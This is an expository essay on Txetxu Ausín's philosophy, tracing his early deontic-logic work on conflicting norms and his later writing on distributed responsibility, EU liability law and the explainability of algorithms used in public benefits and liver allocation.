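# Txetxu Ausín on responsibility, autonomy and human dignity in algorithmic decisions

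## Who is Txetxu Ausín, and what did the early work on conflicting norms argue?

Francisco José (Txetxu) Ausín Díez is a Spanish philosopher who began by studying the logic of legal norms and now works mostly on the ethics of technology, health care and public institutions. He received a doctorate in logic and philosophy of science from the University of the Basque Country in 2000, according to his CV, Ausín Díez (2020). His thesis, *Entre la lógica y el derecho* ("Between Logic and Law"), dealt with paradoxes and conflicts of norms, and Plaza y Valdés published a book under the same title in 2005. He has held a tenured post at the CSIC, Spain's National Research Council, since 2007.

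His move to applied ethics was gradual. In 2020 he still listed legal logic among his fields, alongside bioethics and the philosophy of robotics. In his later CV, Ausín Díez (2023) no longer lists legal logic and adds "disruptive technologies". By then he had founded *Dilemata*, an online journal of applied ethics, and had joined a project on detecting bias in COVID-19 triage algorithms. He chaired the CSIC's ethics committee from 2022 until September 2025, when CSIC (2025) announced a successor. The programme of the Red Española de Filosofía's *Jornada de Ética y Filosofía Política* (2026) lists him as director of the CSIC's Institute of Philosophy.

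The later work concerns algorithmic decision systems, which are software that makes or supports decisions about people, such as a program that ranks patients for a transplant. Such software is usually part of a sociotechnical system, in which people, institutions and devices act together, so nobody can trace the outcome to the device alone. The early work belongs to deontic logic, the logic of what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden. Both deal with the rules that a decision has to respect. Ausín (2013) already uses transplants as an example in *Un enfoque lógico-gradualista para la bioética*: doctors have a duty to transplant when a patient needs it, but where resources are scarce, they may decline if the patient has very little life left to expect. Anyone who writes a program to rank patients has to take both rules into account.

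### From a conflict to a contradiction

In *Lógicas no-monotónicas y conflictos normativos*, Ausín (2000) defines a normative conflict as a situation in which one person is subject to several demands and cannot satisfy them all. Some norms conflict directly, as when one forbids what another permits. Others conflict only in certain circumstances. For example, a lecturer's duty to attend university ceremonies is compatible with a duty never to miss a doctoral class until a ceremony and a class fall on the same afternoon.

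To see why logicians find this alarming, take permission as the basic notion and write Pp for "p is permitted". Ausín then defines the other two:

- Op = ¬P¬p. An act is obligatory when omitting it is not permitted.
- Vp = ¬Pp. An act is forbidden (*vedado*) when it is not permitted.

If one norm permits p and another forbids it, the first gives Pp and the second gives ¬Pp, which is a contradiction. When an act is both obligatory and forbidden, deriving a contradiction takes one more step, because the obligation (¬P¬p) and the prohibition (¬Pp) do not contradict each other on their own. Nearly every deontic logic also accepts that whatever is obligatory is permitted (Op → Pp). The obligation then gives Pp, which contradicts the prohibition. Conflicts that arise through the facts need further premises to produce a contradiction.

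In classical logic a single contradiction is enough to prove anything at all. The proof is short, and Moreso (2018), in *Acerca de la Logica Iuris de Lorenzo Peña*, credits it to the logicians C. I. Lewis and C. H. Langford. Applied to a permission it runs:

1. Pp and ¬Pp (the conflict).
2. Pp (from 1).
3. Pp or q, where q is any sentence whatever (from 2).
4. ¬Pp (from 1).
5. q (from 3 and 4).

If q is "everyone must surrender their house to the state", the law now requires that too. Everything becomes obligatory, so nothing is permissible, and the distinctions that law exists to draw disappear. Ausín quotes the legal philosopher Hernández Marín's joke that a legislator could save a lot of work this way, since one initial contradiction would make the rest of the statute book unnecessary.

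Real legal systems contain conflicting norms, yet lawyers draw sensible conclusions from them every day. Some theorists inferred that norms have no logic. Others looked for a better logic, and in the 1990s several of them borrowed from artificial intelligence.

### Two repairs from artificial intelligence

Classical logic is monotonic, meaning that a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more are added. Everyday reasoning does not work like that. People who are told that an animal is a bird infer that it can fly, then withdraw the inference when they learn that it is a penguin. AI researchers built non-monotonic logics to represent such provisional conclusions in a computer. Legal theorists saw a use for these logics because many norms look provisional too. In W. D. Ross's example, one must keep promises except when breaking one would relieve somebody's distress.

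The first repair Ausín examines keeps as much of the law as consistency allows. Suppose one norm forbids X, a second permits X, and a third requires Y. The two largest consistent sets each contain the third norm and one of the first two. A ranking of the norms by importance then determines which set to reason from. The legal theorist Giovanni Sartor applied two formal models of this kind to law. One came from the study of how a rational person revises beliefs, and its guiding principle is that a person who must revise them in light of new information should give up as little as possible.

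The second repair keeps the norms as they are and changes how inferences are drawn from them. It uses Raymond Reiter's default logic, whose rules have the form "given A, infer C, so long as B can be consistently assumed". John Horty treated conditional duties as defaults. If one condition calls for an act, another calls for not doing it, and both conditions hold, the theory splits into two "extensions", each containing one of the duties. Horty accepts that both duties exist but does not allow them to be combined into an impossible duty to do the act and not do it. Where one norm is more specific than the other, the more specific one prevails, as in the old legal maxim. Henry Prakken made classification provisional too. If a park bans vehicles, an ambulance is an exception to the ban, but with roller skates the question is whether they are vehicles at all.

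Ausín grants that with these systems nobody has to rewrite a huge body of legislation so that every norm lists all its exceptions, and that Sartor had already put a model of legal reasoning into the programming language Prolog. But Ausín objects that the systems cannot, on their own, account for conflicts between norms.

### Choosing a norm does not repeal the other

Ausín's main objection is that when a judge applies one of two conflicting statutes, the other stays in force. Spain's Civil Code requires judges to decide the cases before them, but ordinary judges cannot strike down a statute; only the legislature and the Constitutional Court can. An appeal court may therefore apply the other statute in the same case, or the same judge may apply it in a later one. Ausín takes this point from the Italian legal theorist Norberto Bobbio and cites the appeals over contradictory judgments then pending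 before Spain's Supreme Court.

The traditional rules for resolving conflicts between norms do not show that the law is consistent either. Lawyers prefer the higher norm to the lower, the later to the earlier, and the specific to the general. These criteria can conflict with each other, as when an old specific statute contradicts a new general one, and sometimes none of them applies.

This objection is strongest against belief revision, which removes the losing norm from the set. It is weaker against the approach that only selects a consistent subset to reason from, because the full code remains available for the next case. And Horty, as Ausín reports, rejects the principle that duties never conflict. A defender could say that these logics model what a judge may conclude in a given case and were never meant to record which laws are valid. Ausín would have to answer that a logic of norms should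 explain the conflict as well as resolve it.

Ausín supports the same point with two further objections based on examples. The non-monotonic systems start from duties that hold only until other facts intervene, and they mostly deal with conflicts between a rule and its exception. But when one norm simply forbids X and another permits it, no additional fact about the case is missing. He also argues, following John Searle, that if the losing duty had never been a real duty, it would be hard to explain why people feel remorse or pay compensation after breaching it.

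The fourth objection seems weaker. To allow exceptions, these logics restrict the step from "if A, you must do B" and "A" to "you must do B". Ausín regards that step as basic to legal reasoning and cites the Civil Code's article on conditional obligations. But if a rule has unstated exceptions, the duty does not always follow when A is true, so a logic that allows such exceptions seems to need some restriction on the step.

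### The city centre

His last objection comes with the article's best example. A town has three rules:

- (a) Nobody may use a vehicle in the city centre.
- (b) Anyone who does use one must run it on unleaded fuel.
- (c) An ambulance may drive in the centre.

An ambulance driver who enters the centre breaks no rule. Rule (c) is an exception, so neither (a) nor (b) applies, and the ambulance could burn leaded petrol. A private motorist who enters is breaking rule (a), which still applies. Rule (b) now applies too, but only because of that breach, and it limits the harm to the air.

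Some non-monotonic systems treat (b) like (c), as a case where (a) does not apply. On that reading, a motorist with the right fuel has done nothing wrong, which is clearly not what the town intended. Ausín concludes that one must not confuse a norm having exceptions with someone violating it. The distinction matters to anyone who later asks about blame, because a record containing only "rule (a) did not apply" would fit both the ambulance and the offender.

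Duties that arise from a breach also cause trouble for standard deontic logic, which models obligation on necessity. It includes a closure rule: if doing p logically entails doing q, then an obligation to do p entails an obligation to do q. Ausín rejected this rule together with the philosopher Lorenzo Peña, and the fullest statement is a joint one, by Ausín and Peña, in *La deducción normativa*, also from 2000. They trace most of the known paradoxes of deontic logic to a single pattern, the "paradox of the lesser evil". Transposed to the city centre it goes like this:

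1. You must not drive in the centre.
2. If you drive there, you must drive there on unleaded fuel.
3. You drive there.
4. So you must drive there on unleaded fuel.
5. Driving there on unleaded fuel entails driving there.
6. So, by the closure rule, you must drive there.

The conclusion contradicts the first line, and nobody would accept it. A grimmer version in the literature starts from the rule that a murderer should at least kill painlessly and ends with a duty to murder. Ausín and Peña block the argument at the last step by dropping closure.

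Closure needs a replacement because it also held people to what their principles imply. Their substitute is based on causation. It is unlawful to cause an unlawful result, and unlawful to hinder someone from doing what is lawful. The second rule is the root of a view of rights that returns in Ausín's later work. But the causal effects of a duty need not be duties. For example, if paying my debts ruins me, I had a duty to pay them but no duty to be ruined.

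Dropping closure means also dropping other principles, including the one that a duty to do two things entails a duty to do each. Moreso, reviewing a later book by Peña that uses the same logic, finds this hard to accept. Peña imagines a professor who has a duty to mark the exams and hand in the grades but does not mark them. By the usual principle, the professor must still hand in grades, even invented ones. Moreso replies that the order was always for grades that came from fair marking, so a professor who invents them breaches both parts of the duty. That seems right about the example, but it does not resolve the lesser-evil paradox.

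### Degrees

Ausín and Peña propose a logic that is paraconsistent, meaning that a contradiction does not prove every statement, and fuzzy, meaning that statements can be more or less true. In their view, the two features go together. If an act is lawful to some extent and unlawful to some extent, then it is both lawful and unlawful, so a logic that allows degrees of truth must also tolerate contradictions.

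In his 2013 article, Ausín generalizes this into gradualism, the thesis that many properties hold to a degree and have no sharp boundary. He is the sole author but acknowledges a particular debt to Peña and Marcelo Vásconez. His model is the old puzzle of the heap, in which grains of sand are removed one at a time and no single removal turns the heap into something else. Ausín argues that the facts a norm mentions, such as pain or consent, come in degrees, and so do lawfulness and a norm's force. The judge's unapplied statute, for example, keeps some normative force, which fades the longer courts leave it unused.

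From this he draws the principle that justice requires similar treatment for similar cases. A legal system that draws a sharp line through a continuous range will treat nearly identical conduct very differently. In debates about euthanasia, for example, people usually classify conduct as an act or an omission, or treatment as ordinary or extraordinary, with very different penalties depending on the classification. Ausín, building on earlier work with Peña, treats both distinctions as matters of degree. Dying is also a process, and for someone far along in it, euthanasia shortens the dying more than the life. He concedes that it still cuts off a greatly diminished form of life.

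Gradualism is persuasive as a description of pain, illness or dying. It helps less with a court's verdict, because a judge has to convict or acquit. Ausín replies that two opposed rulings can both be just, one more so than the other, and he would accept a larger role for case law and some loss of legal certainty to allow this. Gradualism also does not explain every conflict between norms. A statute that bans X and another that allows it may both be precise, and Ausín lists other causes of such conflicts, including the number of bodies that issue norms and the gaps they leave.

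### Does law have a logic at all?

One can take both problems seriously and still keep classical logic. Moreso suggests counting only the relevant consequences of a set of norms, leaving out any conclusion that would still follow if an arbitrary sentence were substituted in it. This keeps a contradiction from justifying every conclusion. Taken literally, though, it would also keep a code with a single conflict from justifying any decision, because anything follows from a contradictory code and so no conclusion is relevant. Getting answers would require going back to consistent parts of the code, which is the first of the two repairs. For borderline cases, Moreso prefers to ask whether a statement is true on every admissible way of sharpening its terms. For a person of middling height, neither "tall" nor "not tall" is then true, but "tall or not tall" still is.

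The Spanish legal philosopher Gregorio Robles does not mention Ausín but denies nearly everything the early work assumes. In *Lógica y derecho*, a paper for Spain's Royal Academy of Moral and Political Sciences, Robles (2026) argues that law consists of decisions, and that decisions involve no logic, only argument that an audience may or may not accept. He adds that many legal norms create offices or lay down procedures rather than impose duties, and concludes that deontic logic is "sterile". He also argues that norms that clash do not contradict each other. An order to open and close a door at the same time is impossible to carry out, but the person can do one and then the other.

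Robles and Ausín agree on one point. Robles holds that two incompatible provisions both remain valid until a competent body invalidates one, which is very close to Ausín's objection about the judge.

Acting in sequence, as in the door example, does not resolve every conflict, as a case in the 2013 article shows. A couple, María and José, freeze embryos and separate six years later. Spanish law at the time capped storage at five years and did not say what should happen next. María wants to implant the embryos and José wants them destroyed. The law forbids neither, so by the principle that whatever is not forbidden is permitted, Ausín concludes that each has a permission, but no order of events lets both use theirs. Robles also considers a code that forbids and permits the same conduct, and answers that legal scholarship and case law will have resolved the clash, though the pending appeals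 Ausín mentions suggest that they often have not.

Ausín and Peña give a practical answer to the claim that decision excludes logic. Without shared rules of inference, citizens could not tell what they have to do, and lawyers could not tell what follows from a new law or a repeal. A legislature decides what the norms are, but people still reason about what those norms jointly require. This shows that law needs something like inference, but not that norms can be true or false and so contradict each other. On that point, Ausín and Peña acknowledge that they assume a legal logic is possible.

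Much depends on the definition of "forbidden" as "not permitted". If permission is just the absence of a prohibition, then a code that both permits and forbids X contradicts itself. But if a legislature enacts permissions as it enacts prohibitions, then the code merely contains two provisions that do not fit together, and Robles's description is better. Ausín adopts the first reading in a footnote, without arguing for it there.

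## Who is responsible when an algorithm takes part in a decision?

Someone can break a norm without deserving blame. Since Aristotle, philosophers have usually also required that the person had enough control over the action and knew what they were doing. A driver whose brakes fail without warning lacks control, and a nurse who gives a patient the wrong drug because of a false label lacks knowledge. *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* (Coeckelbergh, 2019) applies both conditions to AI.

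Responsibility for ordinary machines is usually easy to assign. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, explains that the manufacturer passes control to the operator through the operating manual, because the manual describes what the machine will do. People who burn their house down with a candle are responsible for the fire, unless the candle explodes, in which case the manufacturer is responsible because candles don't normally explode. Matthias argues that machines that learn disrupt this arrangement and create a responsibility gap, in which a machine contributes to harm but no person seems to meet the usual conditions for blame or liability.

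### How learning weakens control and knowledge

Matthias gives the example of a lift in an office tower that learns traffic patterns by trial and error while people use it. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer built the lift correctly, but the lift has since changed its own settings, so the manufacturer no longer controls what it does in a given situation. Some mistakes are unavoidable, because this kind of machine improves by making them.

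Knowledge is limited for a different reason. Older expert systems stored knowledge as explicit rules, which an engineer could read and correct. A neural network stores it in the strength of the connections between its units. Engineers can test the network and observe its output, but they can't look up what it has learned or, as Matthias stresses, what it has failed to learn. The people who use the network usually know even less about it.

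Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional concepts cannot bridge. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) calls this position "fatalist" and contrasts it with the "deflationist" view that existing institutions can absorb the remaining uncertainty.

The argument works best for machines that go on learning in use. Many algorithmic decision systems don't, because developers train them, freeze them and later release a new version. Somebody can test a frozen version before using it on people, even if nobody can explain every output. Matthias also concedes, in a note, that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts that learn in use without properly advertising the dangers. Blame could then attach to the earlier choice to put an unpredictable machine where it could hurt someone. Lauwaert and Oimann, in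 *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, also hold that developers who cannot predict a system's decisions have to think harder about possible harm. Some harm will remain that careful people could not have prevented, but societies already spread the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance.

### Many hands and many connected things

In *¿Por qué ética para la Inteligencia Artificial?* ("Why Ethics for Artificial Intelligence?"), Ausín (2021) treats responsibility as a problem of "many hands and many connected things". AI and robotics involve designers, manufacturers, maintenance systems, users and the artefacts themselves, which together form a sociotechnical system. Coeckelbergh had added "many things" to the older phrase "many hands" two years earlier, with the example of a faulty sensor that feeds bad data to an aircraft's software. Ausín does not discuss Matthias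 or ask whether a learning machine escapes control.

Ausín's answer is distributed responsibility. Everyone with a part in the AI belongs to a network of moral responsibility, which they share in "an evolving process". He then adds that the responsibility of artefacts runs parallel to their intelligence, so that one could speak of degrees of artefactual responsibility, just as people distinguish degrees of human competence. He leaves three connected questions open:

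- What is machine autonomy, and which responsibilities and obligations follow for the autonomous entities, their designers and their managers?
- Is the present legal framework adequate for governing AI?
- What new legal instruments will emerging technologies require?

All this takes less than a page and includes no example, so readers have to work out for themselves how the network would operate.

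It is also unclear whether Ausín's account answers Matthias. Lauwaert and Oimann insist that many hands and the responsibility gap are different problems. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 and nearly 200 people died, a crewman had left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the designers had made mistakes too. Several people were responsible, but it was hard to establish who was responsible for what. In a true responsibility gap, nobody is responsible. Llorca Albareda (2024), in *Uncovering the Gap*, thinks the contrast is overdrawn because every supposed gap is either a case of many hands or a case where a collective, such as a company, is the responsible agent. If so, Ausín was right to focus on many hands.

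Suppose a woman who cleans houses applies for an income benefit. A program gives her a high risk score, and an official rejects the application. The score is wrong because a data feed from the tax office counted one month's wages twice.

- The designer trained the program on past decisions, in which officials had often turned down people with irregular earnings. The designer knew the data but not how any particular office would use the score.
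- The supplier connected the program to the tax feed and never tested what would happen with duplicate records.
- The public body chose the score above which officials should normally refuse, and allowed them eight minutes per file.
- The official signed the refusal. Overruling the score was possible, but the screen showed only a number, and automation bias, the tendency to discount one's own judgement in favour of a machine's recommendation, did the rest.

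Everyone involved had partial control and knowledge. The supplier could have run the missing test, and the public body could have allowed more time. This is a case of many hands, as Llorca Albareda would predict. The case would be closer to Matthias's lift if the program kept learning from each day's refusals and picked up a pattern that no test would have revealed. Even then, somebody at the public body would have chosen to let the program keep experimenting on people who need the money for rent.

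### Who answers to the applicant?

The danger of sharing responsibility is that each of the four can blame another. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described this problem of many hands among public officials long before anyone applied it to AI. *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* adds that people who act as one of many tend to play down the ethical importance of their own part.

Coeckelbergh accepts the concept of distributed responsibility but points out that it does not settle how to distribute responsibility. Some contributors are more responsible than others, some have an interest in misrepresenting what they did, and the developers who worked on old software may be impossible to trace. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* adds that the people involved often work for different organisations, with no common hierarchy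 to assign blame. This obstacle applies directly to the benefit case.

*Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) reports a theorem by Braham and van Hees that points the same way. It concerns groups that reach a decision by combining their members' judgements on several criteria, as a hiring panel might. If such a procedure leaves no responsibility gap and avoids "fragmentation", in which different people are responsible for different parts of the outcome, then a single member must be dictating the result. The theorem is about voting procedures and applies to a chain of suppliers only by analogy, but it suggests that some fragmentation is normal when people decide things together and should be expected in a network like Ausín's.

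But the applicant only needs somebody who must give her reasons, correct the record and pay what she is owed, even if the blame is never fully divided. Coeckelbergh calls this answerability, a duty to the person affected by the decision. One party can bear it however the blame is shared. Private law provides for this through joint and several liability, which lets a victim claim the whole sum from any one of the wrongdoers and leaves them to settle the shares among themselves. In the benefit case, the natural party to bear this duty is the public body, which made the decision and is the only party she has dealt with. Ausín's 2021 article contains no such rule, which leaves his network open to the objection.

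In *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, Trystan Goetze proposes a more personal remedy. The makers and users of a computer system should take responsibility for what it does, even when nobody could fairly blame them for it. Goetze thinks they are "entangled" with the system much as parents are with their children. Parents do not control everything their children do, yet others expect them to apologise and put things right. The proposal is attractive as professional ethics, but it offers less to an applicant who has never heard of the supplier and cannot make it behave well.

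### Can an artefact carry part of the responsibility?

The idea that artefacts bear some degree of responsibility is harder to defend than the idea that people share it. Lauwaert and Oimann distinguish between causing an outcome, being a fit target for praise or blame because of it, and having duties that come with a role. The tax feed clearly helped to cause the refusal. But they argue that blame makes sense only if it can affect its target, and present-day artefacts lack the capacity to be affected by it. Even that capacity would not be enough, since a dog can feel pain but nobody holds it morally responsible for knocking over a vase.

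If they are right, making a program more intelligent does not by itself bring it closer to deserving blame, so Ausín's parallel between intelligence and responsibility fails for moral responsibility. The parallel works better for causation, because the more a program decides without human help, the larger its part in the outcome, and the more closely one should look at whoever gave it that part. Ausín's wording leaves unclear which of the two he means. He calls the network "moral", but says only that one "could" consider the degrees.

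Letras Libres (2023), a Spanish-language magazine, notes a common complaint that attempts to hold machines responsible take responsibility away from the companies behind them. Holding a program responsible in the causal sense does not reduce its supplier's responsibility, just as a guard dog's owner is no less responsible because the dog did the biting. It would do so if blame were a fixed quantity to be divided between the program and the supplier.

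Ausín's degrees of responsibility plausibly reflect gradualism, since he had argued for years that morally relevant properties have no sharp boundaries. This is an inference, because the 2021 article never mentions gradualism and cites none of his work on logic. Gradualism would help explain the responsibility of the humans in the network. An official who has eight minutes and a number to go on is less responsible than one who has the whole file and a free afternoon, and no exact point separates the two. But gradualism would not justify artefactual responsibility, because a property can come in degrees and still be wholly absent from some things.

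### The quarrel over "autonomous" machines

Ausín writes of "autonomous intelligent artefacts", and his question about machine autonomy leaves open the possibility that machines have obligations of their own. The Spanish moral philosopher Adela Cortina rejects this vocabulary. In *¿Pueden ser personas los sistemas inteligentes?* ("Can Intelligent Systems Be Persons?"), a talk to Spain's Royal Academy of Moral and Political Sciences, Cortina Orts (2025) argues that no robot is autonomous. In Kant's sense, autonomous beings set their own ends and act on laws they could want everyone to follow. A self-driving car only works without constant human operation, which Cortina would call "external independence".

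Cortina's main example is a May 2016 proposal by the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, which suggested making advanced robots "electronic persons" who could compensate for the damage they caused. More than 200 experts objected, and the proposal failed. Cortina welcomes the outcome but disagrees with part of their reasoning. The experts had argued that giving robots the status of natural persons would give them human rights, which would conflict with the existing declarations. She replies that if robots really were autonomous, people would have to accept that consequence and rewrite the declarations. She thinks the proposal fails because robots own nothing and cannot be held responsible, so claimants would end up pursuing the owners anyway.

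Others use "autonomous" more loosely. The philosopher Antonio Diéguez, in Letras Libres (2023), accepts that a weapon that selects its own targets is autonomous in the sense that it directs itself, though it has no free will. Cortina distrusts this functional sense because people who start by saying that machines act "as if" they were autonomous soon forget the "as if" and overlook the humans who are really responsible. Blázquez Ruiz (2022), in *La paradoja de la transparencia en la IA*, shares this worry and would call the machines "automata".

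Cortina argues persuasively against calling machines "autonomous", but changing the word does not close the responsibility gap. She says autonomous weapons are no more autonomous than anti-personnel mines. But a mine's behavior stays the same, while the gap Matthias describes arises because some machines change after they leave the factory, whatever we call them. Cortina is right that a robot's actions can be traced back to human beings, but those people may not have had the control and knowledge that blame requires. One of her supporting premises, that intelligent systems are competent only in a specific area, is also out of date, since general-purpose models now work across many areas. Her argument still holds without it because it rests more on the systems' lack of conscience and free will.

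### What European law covers

European lawmakers turned to company liability instead of giving robots legal personality. Under the revised Product Liability Directive of 2024, software, including AI, counts as a product, and manufacturers are liable for damage caused by defects even if they were not at fault. Courts must consider, among other things, how a product's ability to keep learning after release affects its safety. The directive partly addresses Matthias's concern, because a manufacturer can have to pay without being at fault. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to bring their laws into line.

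The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. A wrongly refused benefit is a purely financial loss, so the directive would not help the woman in the example. She would have to challenge the public body under national law.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on proving fault. It would have allowed courts to order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, to presume that the fault caused the system's output. The Commission has since withdrawn the proposal. AIhub, a website about AI research, describes the withdrawal as part of a wider retreat, in which meaningful enforcement of the EU's AI Act has also slipped to 2027–2028. The answer to Ausín's question about whether existing law is adequate is therefore mixed. Someone injured by a defective AI product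 has a stronger claim than in 2021, but someone who suffers an unfair decision still depends largely on the rules of their own country.

### Ethics as an alibi and as an advantage

Where the law is weak, much depends on what companies do voluntarily. In 2021 Ausín wrote scathingly that big technology companies use ethics as an alibi (*coartada*) to avoid regulation. Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM put millions of dollars into research centres for "ethical AI", by which they meant responsible practices that nobody could enforce. Most of the published guidelines also relied on self-regulation, and so left out questions of power, legitimacy and ownership.

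The philosopher Aníbal M. Astobiza and Ausín take a very different tone in *Euskadi ante la responsabilidad de crear tecnología confiable* ("The Basque Country and the Responsibility to Create Trustworthy Technology") (2026), a report for a Basque government series. They present ethics as a competitive advantage. The Basque Country cannot outspend the United States or China, but it could sell AI that customers trust, and an "ethical AI" seal might count for as much as an ISO quality certificate.

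Astobiza and Ausín also want governments to build trust before tightening controls. They rely on a review of research on cooperation, according to which punishment among peers greatly increases contributions to public goods in high-trust societies but does little in low-trust ones. Fines and rewards can also backfire if people begin to treat a moral question as a commercial one. Astobiza and Ausín conclude that governments should invest in fair procedures and clear explanations before adding more sanctions or coercive audits.

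That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. Citizens who punish one another for not contributing are in a very different position from a regulator inspecting a company, and a company may comply because it fears a fine, even when trust is low. The proposed order is also partly circular. Astobiza and Ausín list audits and certificates among the things that create trust, so it is hard to see how trust could come first. They may mean that voluntary audits should precede compulsory ones, but a company with something to hide is the least likely to volunteer.

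Their concrete commitments are better than the argument about sequence. They want these to become standard:

- A machine identifies itself as a machine.
- Every system has an identified party who is legally responsible for it.
- Nobody may conceal relevant information when explaining a decision.
- Operators archive the code and data, so that others can repeat the decision.
- An independent auditor checks the system.

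They add that an apology for harm should cost something, for example through a compensation fund. These measures would help a great deal in the benefit case. The archive would expose the duplicated month, and the legally responsible party could not pass the applicant on to the next office, as everyone in the 2021 network could.

Astobiza and Ausín present Vicomtech, a Basque technology centre, as a model of good practice. Each project there goes through an ethics questionnaire, a risk classification with four levels from minimal to unacceptable, and a review by a committee of internal and external members. Riskier projects need extra measures on transparency, privacy and bias, and engineers keep versions of each model and record how it behaves over its lifetime. Astobiza and Ausín disclose that they worked with Vicomtech on redrafting its ethics framework. The new framework combines a code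 of ethics, a code of conduct and the organisation's policy. It includes standard information sheets on each product and suggests possibly adding an ethics officer and an "ethical red team", which would challenge projects on ethical grounds before release.

They insist that this is not a marketing exercise, but they do not say how many projects the committee has stopped or changed. They also helped write the framework they are judging.

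The two texts are consistent on the general role of law. In 2021 Ausín valued ethics as a way of building public trust and denied that ethics or regulation had to hold innovation back. In 2026 he and Astobiza still support European regulation, criticise American companies for regulating themselves and warn against "ethicswashing".

The treatment of Vicomtech is harder to reconcile with the earlier article. Astobiza and Ausín praise the centre for building an internal ethical infrastructure "instead of" relying on self-regulation or external audits. They say the system is meant to improve conduct rather than to punish, but an internal system of that kind is a form of self-regulation, and they no longer mention the independent audit they demand a few pages earlier. In 2021 Ausín had suggested giving independent authorities the power to inspect algorithms. Vicomtech is a regional research centre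 rather than a company like Facebook, so the charge of using ethics to avoid legal regulation may not apply to it. But Astobiza and Ausín also call it "a prototype of public policy in miniature", and public policy would need an inspector whom the companies do not appoint. Because Ausín wrote the report with Astobiza, we cannot tell from it whether he has changed his own mind about independent inspection.

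## Why should an algorithmic decision be explainable?

An independent inspector needs something to inspect, and so does an applicant who wants to contest a refusal. In the benefit case, that could mean three different things:

- Transparency: the public body discloses the program's data and variables and how they lead to a score.
- Explainability: people can understand how and why the program gave this applicant a high score.
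- Traceability: someone can reconstruct the decision afterwards, including its steps, the people involved and its consequences.

A public body could publish every connection strength in a neural network without helping the applicant understand the decision. A decision can also be traceable without being explainable. A good log would record that the tax feed sent the same month's data twice and that an official signed the refusal eight minutes after opening the file, even if nobody could explain how the program calculated risk from wages.

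In his 2021 article, Ausín counts explainability among the main ethical requirements of AI because algorithms affect health care, criminal law, credit and social rights. He concludes that algorithms must be auditable, and suggests that independent authorities could inspect them to reconcile this with the protection of intellectual property. He also says systems should be traceable where values such as health or social assistance are at stake. He admits, in a single sentence, that the process of deep learning applications is hard to explain. He says developers should avoid "black boxes" as far as possible, but not whether a hospital should therefore do without such applications.

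A year later, *"Just" accuracy?* (2022) took up that question for the allocation of scarce medical resources. Rueda and Delgado Rodríguez wrote it with Iris Parra Jounou, Joaquín Hortal-Carmona, Ausín and David Rodríguez-Arias, so the position is the group's and we cannot tell which parts of it are Ausín's.

### London's case for accuracy

The philosopher Alex John London took the opposing view in 2019, arguing that proven accuracy matters more than explanation in medical AI. Doctors prescribe aspirin and lithium without fully knowing why they work, and good evidence that patients get better justifies the prescription. It would be inconsistent to demand more of an opaque program that has passed rigorous tests. Requiring an explanation could also harm patients. If the explainable program is less accurate, some patients will go undiagnosed and others will have tests they did not need.

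The comparison between opaque programs and lithium is weaker than it looks. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) quotes a critic who points out that doctors may not know how lithium works but do know why they prescribed it to a particular patient. With an opaque program, they may not know even that. Blackman and Veerapen reply that a doctor can still check whether the program's training data included patients like this one. That would show whether the program suits the patient, but not why it ranked one suitable patient below another.

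A second objection is that a program that is accurate in one setting may be less accurate in another. One program for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed experts during training but could not grade many images from a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor. This seems to me a reason to test programs where they will be used, which London could easily accept.

Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 publications on whether clinical AI must be explainable and found neither a consensus nor a trend towards one. They complain that many defenders of explainability confuse using an opaque program with letting it decide alone.

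### What fairness adds

Rueda and colleagues concede to London that if justice depends on results, such as lives saved or years of life gained, accuracy usually matters more than explanation, because better predictions mean fewer wasted organs. But they hold that justice also depends on how people reach a decision, and they argue that this procedural fairness requires accountability, avoidance of bias and transparency.

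The case for explainability draws on the philosopher Norman Daniels, who argued that fair rationing needs transparency, public reasons and a way to revise decisions. An unexplained ranking makes all of this harder. A patient who does not get a liver may die, and the family will want to know whether anyone made a mistake. If nobody can follow the program's steps, it is harder to know who was responsible, or whether something irrelevant changed the outcome. Companies that never have to account for their programs also have an incentive to make them harder to understand.

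Rueda and colleagues use a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen to bring results and procedures together. A "culmination outcome" is the result alone, while a "comprehensive outcome" includes the process that produced it. Suppose two hospitals each give a liver to the same kind of patient, one by applying its published criteria and the other because a surgeon owed somebody a favour. The culmination outcomes are the same, but the comprehensive outcomes are very different. Rueda and colleagues conclude that developers should aim for programs that are both accurate and explainable.

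Sen's distinction shows why someone who cares about outcomes can also care about procedures. But it does not settle the original disagreement with London, which was about how much accuracy a hospital should give up for an explanation.

### Who gets the liver?

For about two decades, most countries have given livers first to the patients most likely to die while waiting. Doctors estimate that risk with the MELD score (Model for End-Stage Liver Disease), which uses three measurements from the patient: creatinine, a sign of how well the kidneys work; bilirubin, which builds up when the liver fails; and the International Normalized Ratio, which measures how slowly the blood clots. A doctor can tell a patient which result determined their place on the list.

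MELD uses no information about the donor, which became a problem as hospitals began to accept livers in worse condition. A poor liver may fail in a patient with good prospects, who then needs another, and a good liver may go to a patient who dies when it could have served someone else for years. The UK's Transplant Benefit System therefore uses 28 variables, 7 from the donor and 21 from the recipient, to direct each liver to the patient in whom it should last longest. It does not use AI, and each variable has a linear relationship with the result, so people can still work out how much each one counts, though 28 weights are harder to understand than MELD's three.

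Neural networks can also find non-linear relationships. For example, the donor's age might matter a lot for one recipient and hardly at all for another, depending on the rest of their data. This can make predictions more accurate, but no single weight describes what the donor's age contributes. According to Rueda and colleagues, no one can assess or report the relative weight of each input in these models.

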